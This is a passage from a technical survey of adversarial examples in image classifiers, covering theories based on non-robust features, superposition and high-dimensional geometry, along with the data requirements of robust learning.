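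These calculations show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues assumed that no classifier for their dataset is both accurate and robust, whereas people seem to be both when they classify photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example that has non-robust features but no conflict. Ordinary training on it finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

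Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits when they used few training images, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) developed a defence called TRADES directly from this line of theory. The paper splits a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and its "boundary error", which comes from images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary. The boundary error is the gap between standard and robust accuracy. TRADES lets the developer choose how to balance the two kinds of error. It won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

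### Adversarial examples without predictive patterns

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on Ilyas and colleagues' theory, together with their replies. The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain almost no useful signal. His attack looks for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, still label the image correctly. With f for the target network, f₁ to f₁₀ for the others and t for the wrong label, it minimises:

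L(f(x), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x), y)

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each altered image the next class's label:

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Correct labels after training on the altered images | Next class's labels after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
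| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. A classifier's mistakes can therefore be specific to that classifier. Even with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network learned more from the visible objects (40.4%) than from the perturbations (23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with smaller ℓ2 perturbations.

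He also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a network has to tell black squares from white ones. The images have slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 images, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image, so the cause here was overfitting to wrong labels.

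In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They had claimed that fixing quirks would not be enough while useful but fragile patterns remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples barely transfer to other networks, as their theory predicts for perturbations without useful signal.

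Crawford and colleagues later tried to measure how often adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data and how often they are "adversarial bugs". They ran each altered image and its original through four more networks of the same design. If the networks' outputs differed about as much as they would for a real change of class, the researchers concluded that the alteration had changed patterns in the data. If the outputs barely differed, they called the example a bug. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, very small alterations often produced bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited predictive patterns.

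Cropping, flipping or slightly rotating the image also affects the two kinds of adversarial example differently. At a budget of 16/255, about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, but about 86% of examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label.

Adversarially trained networks resisted both kinds of adversarial example better. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network needed a budget of around 32/255 to change the predictive patterns substantially. That is four times the usual 8/255, so lost or reversed patterns may not explain most of the errors that such networks still make at the usual budget. The method assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues also expect many adversarial examples to fall between the two kinds.

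### Are the patterns really invisible, and really useful?

Other comments in *Distill* questioned what the relabelled images had taught the network. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that PGD might also slightly strengthen visible features. When the wrong labels are random, even a faint catlike shape in the images labelled "cat" could teach a network something about cats. He calculated that such traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of the network's 88%. Labelling each image with the next class avoids this problem, because the visible features then point strongly to the wrong class.

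In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that the formal definition of such features is too loose. Adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one gives a sum that is useful but that an attacker can reverse. The sum meets this definition even though no hidden pattern predicts the label. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but noted that such a feature can't explain their result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the visible part with the wrong class.

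Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own claim, because a copy can do well on real images only if what it copies is useful for classifying them.

Some fragile patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of pattern. The first kind is small and looks meaningless alone, but occurs together with recognisable patterns. The second is just an artefact of the dataset. A classifier that used the first kind would be responding to part of something real.

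Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets as Ilyas and colleagues had, then trained networks on them to predict labels, match altered views of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise as a diffusion model does. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal signals and divided its accuracy by that of a classifier built on a network trained the same way on normal images.

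Networks trained with labels on the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) reached 65% of the normal accuracy. With diffusion training, the non-robust version gave 14% and the robust version gave 86%. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four training methods was 31% for non-robust images and 79% for robust ones. Adversarial examples made for networks trained one way also rarely fooled networks trained another way. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than real features of the images.

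That conclusion doesn't refute the explanation of adversarial examples, because a pattern only needs to help predict labels to mislead a classifier trained on them. Li and colleagues also took their non-robust features from such classifiers, so networks trained in other ways may have different fragile features. But the result may help explain why the plain diffusion classifier is harder to fool than an ordinary network. If learning to remove noise makes little use of these patterns, an attacker gains less by reversing them.

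### Superposition

A more recent explanation attributes the weakness to how a network stores features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's signals. A layer with 20 signals can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on normal images because most features are absent from any one image.

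An attacker can exploit the overlaps by slightly changing many features at once. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.05, raising one feature directly adds at most 0.05 to it. But if 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, raising all of them adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, five times as much. Small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

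*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed, but left open how far this explained real adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 signals and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the network packed in more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

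Because Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to break a layer's signals into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. It reconstructed the signals of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that features overlap less in the adversarially trained networks. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

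The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-step attack raised the number only to 128 in that stage. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in a real network to test whether the network's robustness changed, so they could not say how much of the problem superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted what the attacks should look like. In a simple linear network with an encoder W that compresses the input and a direction w for each class, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to:

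Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

PGD found perturbations close to these, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The overlaps also determined how well attacks transferred between networks. Attacks on one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the training data allowed the class directions to take arbitrary angles, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network.

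Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also changed the scores of other classes, and the overlaps between class directions partly predicted these changes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in the final layer can't be the whole explanation. Earlier layers may also have overlapping features, but testing this would require finding those features. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

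The two theories may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to pack into the same space. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attacker's budget was about five times the largest value a faint feature could take, so the network could hardly have used those features safely.

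Neither theory has settled the question. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still call the origins of adversarial examples "mysterious" and propose a geometric cause instead.

### What a defence would have to do

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a robust classifier has to give up useful signal. When an attacker can reverse a pattern within the perturbation budget, no robust network can rely on that pattern, regardless of the network's size or how it stores features. Training also has to specify which changes people ignore, as adversarial training does through its budget. The lower standard accuracy of robust models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet fits this view. The small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that a large enough network can find other signal to replace most of what it gives up.

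Removing the quirks of a single network doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since they carry no useful signal. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, protects specifically against these quirks, called adversarial bugs. It would leave the predictive but fragile patterns in place.

Li and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with several kinds of learning, because each kind seems to have its own shortcuts. Huang and colleagues tried a limited version of this by combining adversarial training with a diffusion model's representations, but the gains were small.

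If superposition is the cause, the remedy would instead be to store features so that they interfere less. A network with more dimensions could in principle keep all its features and still be robust. Gorton and Lewis expect a large trade-off, because superposition lets a small network do the work of a much larger one. Stevinson and colleagues also found that strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's signals from about 29 effective dimensions to 6. Attacks then followed the overlaps between classes much more closely. Using less weight decay might therefore help, but their measurements of how the attacks worked don't show how much robustness a developer would gain.

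## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some researchers suspect that no training method can eliminate adversarial examples because they follow from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Several theorems show this for artificial data. If the inputs are spread widely enough through the space, any classifier has adversarial examples close to most of them. But the theorems also apply to human vision, and people are rarely fooled by such small changes, so photographs probably violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions. A 2026 study instead attributes adversarial examples to the shape of the regions that networks assign to each class. It found a clear pattern, but its main measurement may only restate that ordinary networks are fragile.

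### How a set can be close to almost everything

The theorems rest on an effect called concentration of measure, which is easiest to see on a sphere. If a point is chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 centred at the origin, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so in 3,072 dimensions a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size. For any equator, the band of points within 0.054 of its plane covers 5.4% of the surface of an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, but about 99.7% of the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions.

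A hemisphere in that many dimensions is therefore close to almost every point outside it. The mathematician Paul Lévy proved that the hemisphere is the extreme case: any other set that covers at least half the sphere has at least as many points nearby. (The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality that Ford and colleagues used is the same kind of result.) Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an explicit version. If a set covers at least half of a sphere in n dimensions, the share of the sphere further than ε from it is at most:

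√(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

For n = 3,072, at most 1.3% of the sphere lies more than 0.05 away, and at most about 1 part in 7 million lies more than 0.1 away.

### From concentration to adversarial examples

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers that covers many kinds of data. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of them. The theorem says that if a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The proof is short:

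1. Suppose the theorem is false. Then at least half of the inputs lie further than b from every error. Call these inputs safe.
2. The safe inputs make up at least half of the total, so at most a share α(b) of all inputs can lie further than b from a safe one.
3. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of a safe input.
4. That contradicts the definition of a safe input, so the theorem must be true.

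More than half of the inputs now lie within b of an error, so concentration applies to that set too, and all but a share α(b) of the inputs lie within 2b of an error. For any classifier with an error rate of 2% on the 3,072-dimensional sphere, more than half of the inputs lie within 0.05 of an error and more than 98% lie within 0.1 of one. This holds regardless of how the classifier was trained or where its errors are.

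The same proof works for evenly filled cubes, Gaussian clouds and lists of independent random values. For strings of n random bits, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) notes that an attacker who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. By Mahloujifar and colleagues' formula for lists of independent values, changing 128 of 3,072 bits would be enough to do this.

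Whether photographs are concentrated in this sense is another matter, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left it for later work.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a dataset whose geometry they knew exactly. Its inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

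"Adversarial Spheres" describes a small ReLU network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric high-dimensional spheres apart. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but PGD restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lay within the data distribution, and each was as legitimate a member of its class as the point it came from.

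Their theorem covers any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere. The average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most roughly:

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the theoretical limit on the average distance to the nearest error is 0.10. With an error rate of 1 in 10 million, it is 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set, and measured them at several points during training. Wherever errors were common enough to count, the average distance was close to the limit, so increasing it much further would require fewer errors.

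A second design shows how errors can stay hidden. This network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which 500 numbers describe:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the α values lay outside this range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the errors from the wrong values cancel out, but an attacker can tilt the point towards directions where they don't cancel out.

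With an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. So adversarial examples are avoidable on this dataset, but only by a classifier that makes almost no mistakes. Ordinary training does not reliably lead to such a classifier. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect boundary and kept training, the average loss fell further, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later built a robust classifier for the two spheres with a different method that compares the distances between data points.

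Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does not apply to real images of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digit images would allow errors about five times as far away, so the network's fragility must have some other cause.

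### Images that fill a cube

Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues assume a classifier that already makes mistakes, but Shafahi and colleagues proved results that hold even for one that makes none. Their results can cover a perfect classifier because they count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, even if the new label is correct. If two classes touch, points near the border are vulnerable under this definition no matter how good the classifier is.

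If pixel values range from 0 to 1, all possible images form a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Suppose a classifier assigns a share f of the cube, at most half, to some class. The share of that class's images that are both correctly classified and safe from changes of length ε is at most:

U × [ 1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + √(2π) ε ) ]

U measures how tightly packed the class is by comparing its peak density with the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube.

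If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10. If a classifier also assigns a tenth of the cube to each class, at least 94% of the images in every class are misclassified or vulnerable at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A change of that size is tiny compared with the distance between two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube, which is about 22.6. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but typical distances between images grow with it, so the same change is relatively smaller in larger images.

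For ℓ∞ changes, the theorem is much weaker. At 8/255, it guarantees only that at least 13% of the images in this example are misclassified or vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues show that this bound can't be made much stronger, because some sets in the cube come close to it. Even if photographs filled the cube evenly, the theorem would not explain why robust accuracy is stuck near 74%.

Photographs fill the cube very unevenly. In the example above, suppose every image in a class had the same eight of its 3,072 values in the darker half of the range. The class would fill at most 1/256 of the cube, so U would be at least 256 and the formula would give a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar, which restricts thousands of values and makes U enormous.

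Robust classification can be easy in a high-dimensional space if the classes are far apart. For example, two classes of images could be random static except for a 5×5 patch in the corner, which is black in one class and white in the other. A classifier that averages the 75 colour values in the patch is always right. The shortest change that fools it has a length of 0.5 × √75, or about 4.3, however large the rest of the image is.

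Shafahi and colleagues made a similar point by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. Since this also doubles the image's ℓ2 norm, the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. Ordinary networks became more fragile on the larger digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

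Digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels have 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. They suggest that photographs vary in more ways than digits and so are packed less tightly, which would lower the limit on any classifier's robustness. They could not calculate that limit for photographs because nobody knows U for a real dataset.

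### Images from a generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the assumption that images fill a simple shape with the assumption that they come from a generative model g, which turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. The model has to be smooth, so that a small change to the numbers causes only a small change to the picture. In the simplest version, the picture changes by at most L times the change in the numbers.

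If no class accounts for more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose label an attacker can switch with a change of length η is at least:

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η²/(2L²) )

Setting η to 2L gives 83%. The list of d random numbers has a typical length of √d. If the pictures have the same typical length and L is 1, a change of size η is about 20% of a picture's length for d = 100, but only 2% for d = 10,000. The danger therefore grows with d, the number of independent ways the pictures can vary.

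The theorem also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer. If two classifiers agree on almost every image, a single change can switch the label that both give to most images.

Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limits for generators with d = 100. On CIFAR-10, the limit means that an attacker can switch the label of at least a quarter of the images with a change of at most 10% of an image's length. In their tests, changes of 0.2% were enough to do this to an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary one. For photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the best network reached 1.4%. Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem allows for classifiers much more robust than these.

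"Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier" proves that a perfect form of purification would work fairly well. It replaces each input with the closest picture that the generator can produce and then classifies that picture. An attacker who can make any change then needs one at least half as large as the change needed by an attacker who must stay among the generator's own pictures. But the proof requires finding the closest picture exactly, which diffusion purifiers don't do.

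### What human vision implies

These theorems about data don't depend on how a classifier works, so they apply equally to a person sorting pictures. People classify photographs accurately, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also classify about 90% of attacked images correctly, which suggests that they are largely robust. If so, any theorem that would rule out this combination of accuracy and robustness must make at least one assumption that photographs don't satisfy.

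Fawzi and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves. If human vision resists small changes, they wrote, no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images. Each theorem has a different way out:

| Theorem | What it assumes | How photographs could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and a classifier that makes some errors | They vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others |
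| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated inputs, and an error rate above α(b) | They are not concentrated, so α(b) is large |
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class is packed too tightly | Similar neighbouring pixels confine each class to a minute part of the cube |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with many random inputs | They vary in fewer ways, or jump abruptly from one class to another |

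A classifier with an extremely low error rate could also avoid the adversarial examples implied by the first two theorems, but people mislabel some photographs, so this probably isn't how human vision avoids them.

One weakness in this reply is that nobody can run PGD on a human brain. The altered images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study were made to fool a network, so the 90% is only an upper bound on human robust accuracy. Someone with full knowledge of a person's visual system might find more damaging changes. Still, a change within 8/255 leaves a picture's visible content nearly intact, and it's hard to imagine one that would make an attentive person call a frog a truck.

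The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result for spheres as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". That seems right for all four theorems. They explain how a classifier can be accurate and still have errors close to almost every input, but they don't show that this must be true of image classifiers.

### The theorem on convolutional networks

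Even if photographs allow a robust classifier, the networks that researchers use might make one impossible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result, but only for networks with random weights, before any training.

A two-class convolutional network H labels an input x by the sign of its output H(x). For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the label with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of weights. The bound doesn't grow with the size of the image. Since the length of an image with N values is typically proportional to √N, the change relative to the image's length shrinks as about 1/√N.

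A simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously and relies on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output H(x) is no larger than some constant a in either direction.
2. The gradient of H at x has a length of at least C, another constant.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3.

An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. Most of the work in the paper is in proving the third fact, which required Daniely and Mehalel to bound how much a random convolutional layer can stretch a signal.

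Other researchers had already proved similar results for networks without convolutions. For convolutional ones, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had shown that adversarial examples exist, but not that they are this close or that one gradient step finds them. The new proof also assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, that the number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and that the function each artificial neuron applies is smooth. The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too.

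A change of about 1/√N of the image's length also fools a linear classifier with random weights, so this is the same √d gap as in the noise explanation. The theorem shows that convolutional layers alone do nothing to close it. The theorem applies to random weights, which training changes, so it doesn't limit what training can achieve. Adversarial training can make convolutional networks much more robust, and some keep around 70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The result does suggest that a network is fragile when training begins, and little in ordinary training pushes it toward robustness.

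### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimensions are to blame, but they mean the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, rather than that of the input space or the data. This manifold is the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to the class. In most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, "confidently" means with a probability above 90%.

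To collect examples from this set, they start with an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They adjust the pixels along the gradient that makes, say, "cat" more probable, keeping the values within range, and stop when the probability passes 90%. Repeating this up to a million times gives a large sample of images that the network classifies as cats, though with an ordinary network they look like static.

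They then measure in how many directions the sample varies. The variance of the sample along each of its principal directions is λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the participation ratio is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the sample varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If it has a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in 99 others, the ratio is only 3.9, because the weak directions hardly count. These are the main results:

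| Source of the images, for one class | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 0% robust accuracy | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Larger photographs, such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, which matches images with captions | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

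CLIP doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues looked for images that it scored as a very close match for a caption. They required a score of 0.6, although real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple caption. The set of matching images had much the same dimension for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

A second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The true figure for the network could be much higher, because this method underestimates high dimensions.

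Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog is close to it. A robust network would need much lower-dimensional regions.

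If this is right, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be more robust, and their regions should lie further from a typical point. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one to the 2024 record-holder. Their plots show a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, though the paper reports no coefficient. The squared distance from random noise to the region was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trends.

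In the most robust networks, a few of the samples looked like real objects. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses from noise, and its regions for those classes had only 80, 133 and 140 dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy, whose regions had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, produced only noise.

### Does the dimension explain the fragility?

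The figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because every sample starts as random noise. An ordinary network is so easy to fool that a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat". The finished sample is then almost the same as the noise it started from, and noise varies equally in all directions. If someone measured N images of pure noise with D pixel values each, the participation ratio would come out at about:

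D / (1 + D/N)

Pure noise would give a dimension of 3,063 for a million CIFAR-10-sized images and about 130,800 for a million images with 150,528 values. Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for the ordinary ImageNet network, so the measured dimensions of these fragile networks are about the same as those of pure noise. The measurements confirm that nearly every point lies close to every class, but the theory is supposed to explain why that is so.

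Different starting points would probably give a very different answer. Tiny changes would be enough to make an ordinary network classify photographs of dogs and trucks as cats, so the altered photographs would vary about as much as the originals, and their participation ratio would be close to 10. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs in one check, but only to measure distances, which were slightly shorter than the distances from noise and closely related to them.

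The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, while the network's figure describes every image it would classify as a cat. People recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and behind visual noise, so the fair comparison would be with the set of all images a person would confidently call a cat. Nobody has sampled that set. It is surely much smaller than an ordinary network's, since people don't see cats in static, but its dimension could be well above 10.

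The correlation across the 18 networks is evidence that robustness goes with lower dimension, but it doesn't show that high dimension makes a network fragile. Adversarial training could change both. The sampling method also links them, because the more a network resists small changes, the further each sample has to move from its noisy start and the less of the original noise it keeps. A robust network would therefore tend to get a lower measured dimension whatever made it robust.

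This also weakens an objection by Salvatore and colleagues to Ilyas and colleagues' theory of predictive but fragile patterns. They argue that the theory can't explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks, because it implies only that the network should ignore certain features. But a network that ignores faint patterns would need larger changes before it classified noise as a cat, and that alone could lower the measured dimension.

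### The toy model

To show how dimension could cause fragility, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a simplified case. They replaced the "cat" region with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately:

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions the ellipsoid doesn't extend in, and it falls to zero as d approaches D. The second term is the distance left in the other directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point.

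For CIFAR-10, they drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the same volume as their estimate for the ordinary network's region. The squared distance is about 500 at low dimensions, and they put it at about 50 at full dimension. Their formula gives only about 11 at full dimension. The mean square of radii spread evenly between 6 and 30 is 372, so R is about 19.3, which is 3.3 less than √(3072/6), or about 22.6. The figure of 50 may come from their simulation, since the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

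Squared distances of 11 and 50 correspond to distances of 3.3 and 7.1, both far too large to account for adversarial examples. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows a distance of at most 1.74, and the usual ℓ2 budget allows at most 0.5. If ordinary networks behaved like the toy model, a typical attack within either budget would fail, but in practice such attacks almost always succeed.

The formula also shows that how close a region is depends on its size and shape as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 has the full 3,072 dimensions, but its expected squared distance from a random point is about 468, nearly the same as for a region with very few dimensions. A real network's region is also unlikely to be an ellipsoid. It could come close to every photograph through thin, winding extensions that wouldn't show up in a measure of overall variance.

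Lower dimension doesn't guarantee resemblance to photographs either. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples overlapped with those in real photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

An experiment that lowered the dimension directly would be more convincing than the correlation. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could do this, but they only measured existing networks. The method would have to do more than teach an ordinary network to label static as "none of these". That might lower the measured dimension, because samples that start from noise would have to move much further before the network labelled them "cat". But the network could remain just as easy to fool on photographs, as Fetaya and colleagues' classifier did after they added a detector for improbable images.

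## Would more data and computing power close the gap?

Adversarial training has improved with more images, larger networks and more computing power. Most of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2020 came from training on millions of generated images. But a formula fitted to past training runs implies that matching people would take about a billion times as much computation as the 2024 record-holder used. In the same formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, probably because some attacked images no longer show the object in their label.

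*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The geometric theorems in the previous part are about whether a robust classifier exists. The results below are about data and computation.

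### Why robust learning may need more images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training to produce a network that resisted attacks on nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They also proved that a shortage of data can cause such a gap even in a very simple task.

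Their task has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The centre of one class is an unknown list of d numbers, θ, and the centre of the other is −θ. Each example is:

x = yθ + Gaussian noise of strength σ

Here θ has length √d. A learner can average yx over its training examples to get an estimate w of θ, then label a new example by the sign of its product with w. Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1:

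1. With a single training example, w is a very poor estimate. Its entries are typically off by about 6, while the true entries have size 1.
2. The noise in a new example has nothing to do with these errors, so over 10,000 entries they mostly cancel out. The classifier is right about 99.7% of the time.
3. An attacker who may change each entry by 0.25 moves every entry against the sign of w. The errors in w now add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 28%.
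4. With ten training examples, w is accurate enough that the same attack almost always fails.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid the need for extra data. One example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. Even an ideal learner gets only a weak estimate of θ from a few examples. If an attacker subtracts that estimate from one class and adds it to the other, the learner can no longer tell the classes apart. The change stays within the budget as long as the estimate is small, and the estimate grows only with more data.

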